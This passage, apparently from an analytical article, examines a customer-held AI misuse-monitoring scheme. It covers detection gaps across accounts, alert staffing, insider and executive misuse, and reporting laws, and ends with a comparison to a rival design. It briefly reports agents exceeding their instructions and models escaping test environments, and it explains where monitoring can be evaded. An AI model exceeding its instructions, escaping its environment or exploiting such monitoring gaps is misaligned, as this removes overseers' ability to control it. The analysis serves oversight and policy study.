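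Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window either. It has argued that monitoring requires storing data for a meaningful period, but as Help Net Security observed, it has never argued that the right period is 30 days. The stolen-key cases suggest why the length matters. A 30-day window could hold all of a three-week operation, while a one-week window would never hold more than a third of it at once. Anthropic has a reason to keep the length secret, since knowing it would help an attacker. But it could still tell customers in confidence, because they need the figure to judge how much they are relying on the software.

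Anthropic also has not said how often the software analyzes the window or how soon a Safety Case follows. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, the attackers took over the victim's whole cloud account about three hours after stealing one developer's access token, so even an accurate alert would have come too late if it arrived the next morning. Anthropic has not described any way for EFS to stop a session by itself, so the real-time classifiers still have to do the blocking.

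### Attackers who use several customers' accounts

If someone used keys stolen from five companies, each company's records might show only part of the activity. EFS could connect the parts only if it compares traffic across customers, and Anthropic has not said that it does. Anthropic's September announcement refers to correlating activity "across time and accounts", but those accounts could all belong to one company, since a single company can have thousands.

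The design suggests that conversations are mostly compared only within each customer, since every customer has its own storage. Conversations on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed service also stay with the cloud company, so Anthropic could not routinely match them against those its direct customers store. Amazon or Google might compare conversations across their own customers, but neither Anthropic nor Pogorelec mentions this.

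On the Claude Platform, Anthropic's software reads the stored conversations of many customers. It could carry a short description of a suspicious pattern from one customer's conversations to another's without copying any text. Some customers might welcome that, but others might see it as the kind of retention they had refused. Anthropic could also compare the classifier results it keeps, although these would help little if the classifiers had labeled each part of the attack harmless.

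In the invented example from earlier, suppose the attacker's 500 requests were split equally among five companies, and each company's monitoring raised an alert at four flags. Each company would then have about a 35% chance of detecting its share, compared with 88% for monitoring that covered all 500 requests. The chance that at least one of the five would detect the attacker would still be about 89%, but there would be more false alarms. At each company, 1.9% of harmless users who made 100 requests would trigger an alert.

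So one company would probably catch the thief and cancel its key. The other four wouldn't know unless somebody told them, and the attack could continue there. In 2025, Anthropic could follow the espionage campaign across accounts and ban each one as it found it, but a bank investigating its own Safety Case can see only what happened at the bank.

The hacktivist in the 2026 report used more than one stolen key, and the keys may have belonged to different organizations. Even complete sharing among Claude customers might not cover misuse of other developers' models. The same report describes a criminal group that stole an AI vendor's keys for several developers' models in one break-in, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude is used.

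### Three arrangements compared

The table compares EFS with plain zero retention, which some customers still have under the temporary exemption, and with the 30-day rule, under which Anthropic holds the data. It covers what each could detect in principle, because no published test compares them.

| Type of misuse | Plain zero retention | Anthropic holds the data for 30 days | EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
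| A dangerous request or conversation | Can detect as it happens | Can detect as it happens, and review later | Can detect as it happens, and review later |
| An attack spread over several sessions | Only through saved classifier results | Can detect within 30 days | Can detect within a window of unpublished length |
| A stolen key used for harmless-looking work | Unlikely from the content | Possible, by comparison with past use | Possible, by comparison with past use |
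| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Possible if one conversation reveals it | Possible, including repeated behavior | Possible, including repeated behavior |
| An attack spread over several customers | Only through saved classifier results | Possible among the customers whose data Anthropic holds | Not stated |

Within a single company, EFS should be able to detect nearly everything that the 30-day rule could, provided the window is about as long and Anthropic runs similar software on the text. It detects much more than plain zero retention does, especially stolen keys and attacks spread over several sessions, so a bank that would never have let Anthropic store its conversations is easier to protect under EFS. If a company switches from the 30-day rule to EFS, its own monitoring may be just as good, but Anthropic can no longer compare that company's conversations with those of other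 customers.

That loss is smaller than it looks, because the June rule already left some customers' data with Amazon or Google. When AWS announced Fable 5.1, it told Bedrock customers that Amazon's personnel would do the human review and that they could use the model without sharing data with Anthropic. Under the June rule, an attacker with one key from a Bedrock customer and another from a direct Anthropic customer could already have split the evidence between two companies.

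## What a customer must do when an alert arrives

Once EFS has created a Safety Case, the customer does the rest of the work. Help Net Security pointed out that a regulated company therefore has to staff the alert queue itself. Suppose the bank's alert arrives on a Thursday evening, after someone using the programmer's credentials has asked Claude how to copy customer records without being noticed.

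### Finding the conversations and the person

When the analyst on duty opens the Safety Case, he finds no prompts or responses, so he has to look for them in the bank's storage. Anthropic has not publicly described which search details the alert includes. He would need at least a time range and something that identifies the account, such as a workspace or an API key. With only a time range, he might have to open thousands of unrelated conversations.

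The security analyst investigating an alert may also need permission to read the conversations involved. A bank's conversations with Claude can contain legal advice or information that could move a share price, and the analyst may not have clearance for either. If the bank hasn't decided in advance who may read them, the investigation could stall soon after it starts.

The stored text will show what was asked but may not identify who asked it, since an application might send hundreds of employees' requests through one API key. The Compliance API, which lets a customer's security software collect records of activity in the customer's Claude account, may help. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations* explains that Claude Platform customers can see administrative events, such as the creation of a key or a change to a workspace, and some events involving files. They can't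 get prompts or responses this way. Anthropic keeps this activity feed for six years, so the bank could still look up a key's origin long after deleting the conversations.

The listed events don't include individual requests to the model, however. To connect a request to an employee, the bank needs its own sign-in records, network logs and application logs. Developers can also use a beta feature, which Anthropic lists as compatible with EFS, to send step-by-step technical records of their programs' activity to a monitoring service of their choice. All of this has to be in place before the alert, because an application that never recorded which user triggered which request can't supply that information afterward. Giving every programmer and application a separate key in advance also makes it much easier to trace a request.

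### Deciding what happened

The same suspicious conversations could have four explanations, and each calls for a different response.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | First response |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A manager confirms the project, and the code targets only systems the bank agreed to test | Close the case and record the reason |
| Stolen credential | The requests came from an unfamiliar network or device, or while the programmer was away | Cancel the key and look for how the thief got it |
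| Runaway agent | An AI agent took steps that its instructions did not call for | Stop the agent and withdraw its access to other systems |
| Deliberate misuse | The programmer sent the requests herself, and nobody had authorized the work | Restrict her access and involve the legal and personnel departments |

The analyst would do better to start with records the programmer can't change, such as the list of approved security tests and the network address behind each request. Asking the programmer is the quickest check, but it would warn her if she is responsible for the misuse.

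Theft and deliberate misuse are the hardest to tell apart, because the text of the requests can be identical. A guilty employee can say that someone stole her key. Even if the requests came from her laptop, an intruder who controlled it could have sent them, so the analyst would have to examine the laptop for signs of a break-in.

With a runaway agent, the conversation usually contains the instructions and the agent's actions, but only part of the consequences. According to Anthropic's retention documentation, the tools that let Claude run commands and edit files work in the customer's own environment. If an agent used them to get into an internal database, the database's logs would show what the agent read or changed. A case can also have two explanations, as when the bank approved a security test and the agent then attacked a system outside the test's scope.

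### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

Anthropic hasn't described any way for EFS to stop a session, so the bank has to act. If a key has been stolen, the obvious first step is to cancel it, which the analyst can do without knowing who the thief is. But if several applications share the key, a service that customers depend on may also need it, and staff may hesitate to cancel it at night because of an alert that could be false. The decision is much easier if each application has its own key.

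Canceling a key doesn't undo what the thief has already done. If Claude supplied working exploit code on Thursday afternoon, the thief can run it on Thursday night without Claude. The bank therefore has to repair the flaw and check whether anyone tried the exploit against its payment software or copied customer records.

The analyst should copy the Safety Case, the conversations and the related logs to separate storage that the people under investigation can't alter. Otherwise a routine deletion rule could remove the oldest conversations during the investigation. He also must not disable the encryption key as an emergency measure, because that could lock the bank out of its own evidence.

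Some of the evidence may not be in the bank's storage, because uploaded files and data from Claude's code-execution containers stay with Anthropic. An investigator who looks only at the EFS records could miss a document the thief uploaded to Claude, or learn of it too late to request it.

### The workload of false alerts

Most alerts could be false even if the detector is accurate, because few accounts are misused. To use invented numbers again, suppose a company has 20,000 accounts and 2 are being misused. The system catches 90% of misuse, so it raises 1.8 real alerts on average. It wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 19,998 accounts, but that adds about 20 false alerts. Only 1.8 of the 21.8 alerts, or roughly 8%, are real.

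Suppose also that these alerts arrive over a month, that an analyst needs four hours to settle each one, and that a real case takes another 40 hours to contain and document. The company would spend about 159 hours, roughly a month of work for one full-time employee. About half of that time would go to false alerts.

| Harmless accounts wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Staff hours |
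|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 | 1.8 | 47% | 87 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1.8 | 8% | 159 |
| 1% | 200 | 1.8 | 0.9% | 879 |

The workload depends mostly on the rate of false flags. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add only 0.2 real alerts, while a tenfold rise in false flags would require five or six full-time employees instead of one. Anthropic has not published the false-flag rate for EFS, so a company can't work out its staffing needs before it joins the beta.

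The 1% that Zhang and colleagues reported for Claude's self-assessment of conversations is a poor substitute because it applies to each conversation. If every harmless conversation had an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an account with 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. EFS would have to be far more selective than that before alerting a person.

Anthropic has faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* (Stan, 2026) describes the company's search for cybersecurity evaluations in which models had gotten out of their test environments. The search found four such evaluations in about 481 million transcripts. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the transcripts would have produced about 481,000 false flags, so a search of that size needs several rounds of automated screening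 before anyone starts reading.

False alerts also make analysts more likely to dismiss real ones. An analyst who has closed eleven false cases in a row may spend less than four hours on the twelfth. If analysts wrongly closed one real case in five, the company would catch 72% of misuse, even though the software detected 90%.

A company can reduce its analysts' workload by giving them an up-to-date list of approved security tests, so they can close alerts from those tests in minutes. Suppressing all alerts from the testers' accounts would be riskier. Testers have good reason to produce exploit code, so if someone stole one of their accounts and used it to do the same, the activity could easily pass for legitimate work.

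Total hours also understate the staffing problem, because alerts can arrive at any time. A team that works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. Keeping one analyst on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, before holidays and sick leave. Large banks already have round-the-clock teams, and EFS gives them one more source of alerts. A smaller company may have nobody on duty when the Thursday alert arrives.

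Whether a delayed investigation can still limit the harm depends on how long the attack lasts. An investigation the next morning would come too late to stop an intruder who needs only three hours, but one that took several days could still have cut short the three-week campaign by the criminals linked to ShinyHunters.

Companies can hire outside help. Anthropic's list of Compliance API integrations includes eSentire, a security company that monitors Claude use around the clock and investigates threats for its customers. Its service uses both conversation content and activity records, but the Compliance API doesn't supply conversation content for the Claude Platform. A bank that uses EFS on that platform would have to give eSentire's staff access to the stored conversations it had worked to keep from Anthropic.

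### The customer and Anthropic as investigators

The customer's greatest advantage over an outside reviewer is context. The bank can find out within minutes whether it ordered a test of its payment software, whether the programmer was on vacation and whether the code targets its own systems. The conversations may not include any of this, so a reviewer with only the text would have to guess or ask.

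Law and professional rules can also be a reason for the customer to do the review. In September, Anthropic said that customers can show privileged legal documents, non-public information and drug-safety reports only to certain people. Customers' own staff already have the training and clearance to read this material. Anthropic still considered human review worthwhile for confirming misuse and clearing false positives, but customers objected to having Anthropic's employees do it.

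But the people cleared to read a conversation may not be able to judge it. A bank's security team can probably recognize exploit code. EFS also looks for biological misuse, and the team is much less likely to include anyone who can tell whether a question about altering a virus is routine science or a step toward a weapon. A bank that received such an alert would have to find its own expert or decide to send the text to someone outside.

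*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's specialist team for this work, which combines policy, enforcement, data science, engineering and threat intelligence (the study of attackers and their methods). Its staff can recognize a technique in one customer's conversations after seeing it in another's. The bank sees only its own traffic, so its analyst may mistake a new kind of attack for an odd but harmless experiment.

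A provider's review can also fail, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic's did. Roughly 50,000 people working for outside vendors had access to models without the usual blocking. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging of flagged traffic, so nothing reached the reviewers. Anthropic later searched the contractors' messages with Claude Sonnet 5, which was possible only because the raw transcripts still existed. EFS customers also keep their transcripts, at least for a time, so a company that discovers a similar gap could search them.

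Under Google Cloud's standard monitoring of advanced models, including Claude Fable and Mythos, authorized Google employees may assess flagged prompts and ask the customer for clarification. If the customer doesn't address the problem, Google may suspend the customer's access. The reviewers can learn from the customer that the prompts came from an approved security test, but the customer must accept that Google's employees may read its prompts.

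EFS customers must do the combining themselves. One customer, a bank that Anthropic quoted in September, said that its logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to", which would allow the bank to show Anthropic a puzzling excerpt. Anthropic's public descriptions of EFS do not make clear whether the company's specialists would be available to help, or how quickly.

According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock customers who are eligible for EFS have plain zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 only through December 31, 2026. After that, Amazon will store their traffic for up to 30 days, and its standard terms allow AWS employees to review what the classifiers flag. A customer that wants its own staff to do the reviewing therefore has until the end of 2026 to set up EFS and find reviewers.

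### What Anthropic stops learning

When Anthropic's reviewers confirm misuse under the 30-day rule, they learn what the attacker wrote and that the software was right to flag it. Under EFS, they learn these things only if the customer tells them. If customers don't report whether alerts were real, Anthropic can't calculate how many are, so it may not notice if, for example, an update doubles the false alarms at banks.

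Without the text, Anthropic also loses examples of new techniques. It could train a classifier against the Amazon researchers' bypass in June only because it knew the technique. If a thief used a similar technique with the bank's key, the bank's analyst might cancel the key and close the case without realizing that the prompt would work at other companies. Even if the analyst did realize this, Anthropic couldn't train its classifiers on the conversations in the bank's storage, because EFS's rules forbid it. Anthropic's engineers might write similar examples themselves if the bank described the technique to them.

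Anthropic would also be less able to warn other customers. Its 2026 threat report explained how one group divided its attacks among many AI agents, and the company could hardly have written that account without reading the group's conversations. An attack that came entirely through EFS customers might never appear in such a report.

Anthropic still has other data for improving its detectors. It stores conversations from consumer accounts and from businesses under the 30-day rule, and it keeps its classifiers' results under ordinary zero-retention agreements. But the businesses that choose EFS are disproportionately banks, hospitals and law firms with strict confidentiality rules. If Anthropic improves its detectors mainly on other customers' traffic, they could slowly become less suited to the traffic of these businesses.

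Customers seem to have a way to report their findings. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) says that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and "reports back to Anthropic". Abdullahi appears to be the only journalist to mention this step, and Anthropic's September announcement leaves it out, so it is unclear whether a report is compulsory, whether it has to include any text, and what Anthropic does with it.

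A customer could send Anthropic a useful report without revealing anything confidential. Suppose 100 customers each had 22 alerts a month and told Anthropic only which of the four explanations applied to each one. Anthropic would have 2,200 verdicts a month, enough to measure its false alarms and see which kinds of misuse were growing. It still wouldn't learn about attacks the software had missed, and some verdicts might be unreliable because some customers would have reason to keep quiet about their own employees.

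## Who answers when a customer's own staff misuse the model

A company's reasons for keeping quiet depend largely on whom the misuse hurts. If a bank's programmer uses Claude to steal the bank's customer records, the bank is a victim and wants to catch her. If she uses the bank's account to break into another company, the attack came from the bank, and its managers may fear a lawsuit or losing access to Claude. The other company may never find out that Claude was involved. In both cases, EFS sends the alert to the bank's security team.

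### An employee acting alone

Insider misuse is harmful use of the model by someone with legitimate access through the customer, such as an employee or contractor. When the programmer acts alone, the security team will probably be the first to learn of it, from the Safety Case. The bank can then cut her off from every system she uses, examine her laptop, question her and dismiss her.

Anthropic can block a request or suspend an account, but it may not know which employee is using the account. Geoffrey Mattson, head of the identity-security company SecureAuth, says in *Fable 5's Double Exposure* (Willing, 2026) that an AI provider can get a user's login information, "but that's hardly rigorous".

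The security team usually has little reason to protect her, but her manager might have one, especially if he gave her more access than she needed or ignored earlier complaints. The bank therefore shouldn't let him decide whether the alert is serious.

Once the bank has stopped her, its interests start to differ from the public's. It can dismiss her, fix the flaw and tell nobody. She could then take a job at another company that uses Claude, and neither Anthropic nor her new employer would know what she had done. Many American employers confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment, because they fear a defamation suit.

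### An outsider with an employee's credentials

A company whose key has been stolen has a strong reason to stop the thief, who is using its account and may be inside its systems. The security team learns of the theft from the alert and can cancel the key, though companies sometimes hide even crimes committed against them.

In 2016, two hackers used stolen passwords to get into Uber's private code. They found a key to Uber's Amazon storage in the code and copied data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber's chief security officer, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a program meant for people who report flaws honestly. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and in 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony.

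Uber had its own breach to hide, whereas the worst harm from a stolen Claude key may fall on outsiders, such as the organizations that the criminals linked to ShinyHunters attacked. Canceling the key solves the owner's problem, but the organizations already attacked still need to know what the thief took.

Under EFS, the best record of whom the thief targeted and what data they stole may be the conversations in the key owner's storage. The owner may have no relationship with any of the victims, and its lawyers may advise against contacting them in case a warning reads like an admission of fault. Anthropic itself notified affected organizations when it uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign, but it may not know whom to warn if only the key owner can read the conversations.

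### A misuser who runs the system or handles the alerts

The analyst on duty could be the person misusing the model. He could then close an alert about his own requests by recording it as an approved security test. He would also learn which of his requests the software flagged, so he could change his method and try again.

An administrator could also shorten the time the bank keeps conversations, revoke the monitoring software's permission to read them, or disable the encryption key. The last two might interrupt the bank's use of Claude, which other people would notice, so a careful insider would probably prefer to close alerts one at a time.

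In other settings, the people who would investigate misconduct have committed it themselves. In 2019, eBay's senior director of safety and security led a campaign of threats and harassment against a Massachusetts couple whose newsletter criticized the company. He and members of his team tried to mislead the police, and he deleted evidence. An alert about any of this would probably have gone to his own department. A court later sentenced him to nearly five years in prison.

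A company can protect itself by making sure no single person controls both the alert and the evidence. For example, a bank could send a copy of each Safety Case to its internal auditors, who don't report to the head of security. It could also keep the storage account's audit log in a separate cloud account with different administrators.

Auditors can also reopen a random sample of closed alerts. If an insider has closed three alerts to hide misuse, reopening one closed alert in ten gives the auditors about a 27% chance of picking at least one of them. Reopening half raises the chance to about 88%. For a company with 22 alerts a month that each take four hours to settle, reopening half would take about 44 hours a month. It would take less time to have someone outside the security department check every alert that involves the department's own staff or an administrator.

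None of this helps if the insider can delete an alert before anyone else sees it. To expose deletions, Anthropic could give the auditors a monthly count of the Safety Cases its software created, which they could compare with the bank's files. The count would reveal nothing confidential, but Anthropic has not described such a service.

A small company may have one person who sets up the storage, manages the key and answers the alerts. If that person misuses Claude, quite possibly nobody else will see the alert.

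### A company whose managers approve the misuse

The bank's executives might order its security team to break into a competitor's network, or to retaliate against hackers by attacking their servers. US law has no general exception that lets a victim hack back. The software may recognize the attack and create an accurate Safety Case, but the alert goes to the team carrying out the order, and the executives with the authority to stop the team have a reason to stay silent because they gave the order.

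An employee who objects can go to the authorities, at some risk to his job. Otherwise, the attack will be discovered only if the victim, the police, or Anthropic's real-time checks detect it. Under the 30-day rule, one of Anthropic's reviewers might have read the conversations, so moving the review to the customer weakens oversight the most in this case.

Such cases are probably rare among EFS customers, because Anthropic approves each organization and many are regulated companies with much to lose. But the possible harm is greatest at organizations permitted to do advanced security work. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards*, approval under its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) by default covers only work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, plus some independent research into flaws. Work for outside clients requires a separate application.

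Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in that program to help it monitor misuse, but it exempts internal use by organizations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos. Once EFS is generally available, eligible members will be able to keep the data themselves. If one of them then attacked a competitor, it would be breaking the limit on internal use, and it would also be the one to receive the alert.

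### What Anthropic can still do

Anthropic says its Usage Policy, real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply under the temporary zero-retention offer. It has not published an equivalent statement for EFS, so the basis for each of these controls under EFS has to be found in another source.

The Usage Policy, which sets out what customers may not do with Claude, applies to business customers generally, and Anthropic has published no exemption for EFS customers. The real-time classifiers also stay on under EFS. Anthropic probably keeps the classifiers' results, because its rule on keeping them covers zero-retention agreements and EFS is now one of those arrangements, though the rule doesn't mention EFS by name.

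Anthropic's general terms are the main source on suspension. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, Anthropic can slow, suspend or permanently end a customer's access without notice over violations of the Usage Policy. Anthropic also disclaims liability for any losses a suspension causes, in a clause of the Commercial Terms that ConductAtlas reproduces. Anthropic hasn't said whether it could withdraw only EFS, though it has little need for that power if it can suspend the whole account.

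Anthropic therefore seems to keep all its main powers but has less information about when to use them. *System Trust and Reporting* says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, and that it may act "if we learn" that a user has broken its rules. Under EFS, Anthropic could learn this from a classifier or a victim, but perhaps not from the Safety Case.

Suspension also punishes a whole company for one employee's conduct. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with 60 employees. The notice didn't say which rule Belo had broken or how, and Belo could respond only through a Google form. A security chief who knows of that case might hesitate to report a single bad employee to Anthropic.

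### Whether a customer has to report anything

Anthropic has not published a rule requiring customers to open a Safety Case, settle it by a deadline, or tell anyone the result. Abdullahi mentions customers reporting back to Anthropic but doesn't say they must.

Anthropic's standard Commercial Terms, at least in their 2025 version, partly address who is responsible when a customer's staff misuse the model. They make the customer responsible for all activity under its account and require it to tell Anthropic promptly if it believes the account has been compromised. The customer must also cooperate with reasonable requests for information about compliance with the Usage Policy.

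Under those terms, a bank would probably have to tell Anthropic about a stolen key, but it would have no clear duty to report misuse by its own programmer unless Anthropic asked, and Anthropic would need some reason to ask. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, which may contain stricter rules.

Under US law, a company generally has no duty to report a crime it discovers or to warn the victim. Concealing a felony, one of the two federal offenses the jury convicted Sullivan of, requires an active step to hide the crime, so saying nothing usually isn't enough. Destroying the conversations to obstruct a federal investigation would itself be a crime.

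Ignoring an alert could lead to an expensive lawsuit. An employer usually isn't liable for an attack that an employee carried out for her own purposes, because it wasn't part of her job. But the victim could still argue that the employer supervised her negligently, and a Safety Case left unopened for two weeks would be strong evidence of that. A company with no monitoring could at least say it didn't know. EFS therefore gives a customer a better chance of stopping an attack, but it also creates a record of the customer's failure if it doesn't stop one.

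### Products built on Claude

When a business uses Claude inside another company's product, the company that holds the conversations may not employ the person who wrote them. Two makers of such products described different arrangements in September. Cognition said customer data and identities "never leave our side". Snowflake, a data company, said the data stays in the customer's environment, under keys the customer controls.

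Suppose the bank's programmer uses a coding product whose maker holds the data. The maker gets the alert and can close her account, but it can't question her or examine her laptop, and it may not know whether the bank had ordered a security test. The maker could also lose the bank's contract over a false accusation, so it has a reason to wait for stronger evidence.

If the bank holds the data, it can investigate the programmer but may not understand the product. The maker's software adds its own instructions to what a user types, and a badly written instruction could cause an agent to do more than the user asked. The bank might then blame an employee for a fault in the product. Whichever company holds the data, the two need a contract that settles who receives the alert, how quickly it reaches the other company, and who tells any outside victim.

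AI agents make the question harder because one agent can start others, which can start more. Mattson told Willing that when an agent uses Anthropic's API, there is "very little standardized way to detect who is actually responsible". The maker of the product would need to record which person's request started each chain of agents.

Anthropic's user profiles feature might help. It lets a company send Anthropic information about its own end customers, without any prompts or responses. Anthropic keeps the profiles until the company deletes them, and they fall outside EFS. With good profiles, Anthropic might be able to act against one end customer when it might otherwise have to suspend the whole product. According to ConductAtlas, people who use an app can lose access because its developer broke the rules.

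### Reporting laws and the developer's knowledge

Some laws that might expose misuse put the duty on the AI developer, and others put it on the company where the incident happened. Only the second group is sure to work if Anthropic never learns of the incident.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | If Anthropic never learns of the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | AI developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | The deadline never starts |
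| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No report from the developer |
| US rule for national banks, 12 CFR Part 53 | Bank | Its regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | Still works |
| US securities rules, Form 8-K | Public company | Investors | Four business days after judging the incident material | Still works |
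| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 33 | Company responsible for the personal data | Data-protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware | Still works |

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, also covers far fewer events than its term "critical safety incidents" suggests. One kind of incident is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts toward this only if the model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, so even a huge theft might not qualify if the programmer directed each step herself.

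When an incident qualifies, the developer has 15 days from discovering it to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A customer that knows about the incident has no duty under the law, though it may use the reporting channel that the state must provide for the public. The law's whistleblower protections cover only certain employees of the developer, so an analyst at a bank would have to rely on other laws.

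The EU AI Act requires more of the developer, because under Article 55 it must track serious incidents as well as report them. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the EU's code of practice for these models, which Anthropic has signed, a developer should look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports and tell users how to report them. Anthropic can do this without access to customers' conversations, but it is more likely to find an attack that made the news than one a company dealt with privately.

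Article 26 of the Act does require a company that uses a high-risk AI system to inform the system's provider immediately, and then the authorities, when it identifies a serious incident. But this applies to uses the Act classifies as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan, and searching for flaws in payment software generally isn't one. The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

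Even a developer that has the records can take months to find an incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* points out that Anthropic didn't find a January incident of its own until August. To find it, Anthropic had to flag 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If a customer deletes its conversations after 30 days, a search seven months later would find nothing.

The customer's own duties don't depend on what the developer knows, but they mostly concern harm to the company's own systems, investors or personal data. Several of them may apply if the programmer copies the bank's customer records. But if she uses the bank's Claude account to break into a retailer, the retailer has the duty to report, and it can't do so until it discovers the attack, which could be weeks after the bank does.

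A draft US bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description fits a runaway agent much better than a programmer who uses Claude to do exactly what she wants, so the draft may do little about deliberate misuse.

Suppose, though, that a bank's Claude agent broke into a supplier's systems without being told to. Anthropic could be liable even if it never knew of the incident, as long as the supplier could connect the damage to Claude. The best evidence would be in the bank's storage. A court could order the bank to produce it, but the bank might have deleted it before anyone sued. Anthropic would have the same difficulty getting evidence for its defense, so if the bill passed, it would have a strong reason to require EFS customers to report such incidents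 promptly.

### How US banks report their own staff

American banks have long investigated their own employees under a rule that also requires them to report suspected crimes to the government. For national banks, the rule is 12 CFR 21.11, issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it suspects a federal crime against or through the bank and has a substantial basis for identifying one of its own people as having committed or aided the crime. The rule covers insider crimes of any amount, while the reporting threshold for most other suspected crimes is at least $5,000.

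The bank has 30 days to file the report after first detecting the facts. It must keep the report and supporting records for five years and promptly notify its board. If the suspect is a director or executive officer, the bank must tell the directors who aren't suspects and must not tell the suspect. Federal law protects the bank from civil lawsuits over the report, and regulators can act against it for failing to file.

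EFS has no published equivalent to most of these rules. A bank must report an insider case to someone outside the bank by a fixed date, while a Safety Case can stay with the department that closed it. The bank rule on suspected directors also deals with managers who approve misuse, at least when some directors aren't involved.

AI companies have adopted more of the first half of banking's system, checking customers before serving them, than of the second. Mattson predicts that providers of very powerful models will have to certify that they know a customer's intention is good. Anthropic's approval process for EFS and its verification programs for Mythos go some way toward that. The second half requires a bank to keep monitoring customers after accepting them and to report what it finds to the government.

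The bank rule wouldn't cover every misuse of Claude even at a bank. If the programmer copied customer records, the bank would be the victim and would probably have to file. If she attacked an unrelated retailer from her desk, the crime might not be committed against the bank or through one of its transactions. Hospitals, law firms and software companies have no equivalent general duty.

Anthropic would not receive the report either. The law forbids a bank from revealing that it has filed one, although the bank may share the underlying facts. A bank could therefore meet its duty to the government while Anthropic kept serving the same account, unaware that anything had happened.

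Mandatory reporting has weaknesses. Financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023, more than investigators could pursue individually. A similar rule for Claude should cover only confirmed misuse, because most Safety Cases could be false alarms. Mandatory reporting also depends on adequate monitoring. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses in 2024, prosecutors said it had left most of its transactions unmonitored for years and that five employees had helped criminals move money.

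### Whether the customer should have this responsibility

One argument for customer review is that large companies already investigate their own staff. Anthropic says its customers have long monitored for insider risk and wanted help extending that to AI agents. A bank, for example, already has investigators, personnel rules and lawyers who know how to suspend an employee fairly. But companies built these programs mainly to protect themselves. The bank's investigators may be good at finding employees who steal from it but have no procedure for telling someone outside the bank that an employee attacked him.

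Confidentiality law is a good reason to keep Anthropic's staff from reading a law firm's conversations. It is a weaker reason for telling Anthropic nothing, because a customer can report misuse without sending any of the text. OpenAI's competing design also alerts the developer, so a customer's wish for privacy doesn't by itself rule out alerting the developer.

The employer's authority over its staff is harder to replace. Anthropic can't search an employee's laptop or require her to answer questions, and it would often need the employer's help to establish that the requests came from her and not a thief. But that authority doesn't extend to users of a product the company sells, and it doesn't help when the company's managers ordered the misuse.

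Critics will object most strongly to the conflict of interest, since the company that may be embarrassed or sued decides what the alert means. Companies in many fields investigate themselves, and regulators often rely on the results because someone outside can usually check the work and punish a company that hides the truth. A bank examiner can check some EFS cases, but a software company with no such regulator may never have to show its closed alerts to anyone.

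Anthropic could reduce the conflict by changing what happens to a customer that reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing access to Claude would cost a company $10 million, and the company thinks there is a 5% chance of this if it reports an employee. The expected cost of reporting is then $500,000. If the company stays silent, it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will discover the misuse, which would cost it $30 million in penalties and lost business. The expected cost of silence is $300,000, so a company that cares only about money keeps quiet.

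If Anthropic promised not to suspend customers that promptly reported misuse and stopped it, customers could expect to lose almost nothing by reporting. The promise would need an exception for misuse that managers had approved, and companies where that happened wouldn't report it anyway. For those companies, Anthropic would still need a count of alerts or some other signal that doesn't depend on the customer's honesty.

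## OpenAI's competing design

OpenAI built a signal of this kind into Private Safety Processing (PSP), the monitoring system it previewed on August 19, 2026. PSP resembles EFS in most respects. Software looks for misuse spread over many requests, the customer can keep the text in its own storage, and the customer investigates the alerts. But OpenAI also receives a short notice when the software finds a risk. Anthropic says its alerts go to the customer, and it may receive nothing itself.

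The two companies had seemed further apart in August. A Chinese trade report, CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), quoted Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, comparing PSP with Anthropic's June rule. He said Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. About a week later Anthropic announced EFS, which leaves the case, and possibly the alert, with the customer, so Anthropic may now see less than OpenAI rather than more.

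### From the request to the signal

In addition to OpenAI's existing automated checks, PSP searches across related exchanges. For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure they control. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the setting called "ZDR with Private Safety Processing" requires this storage.

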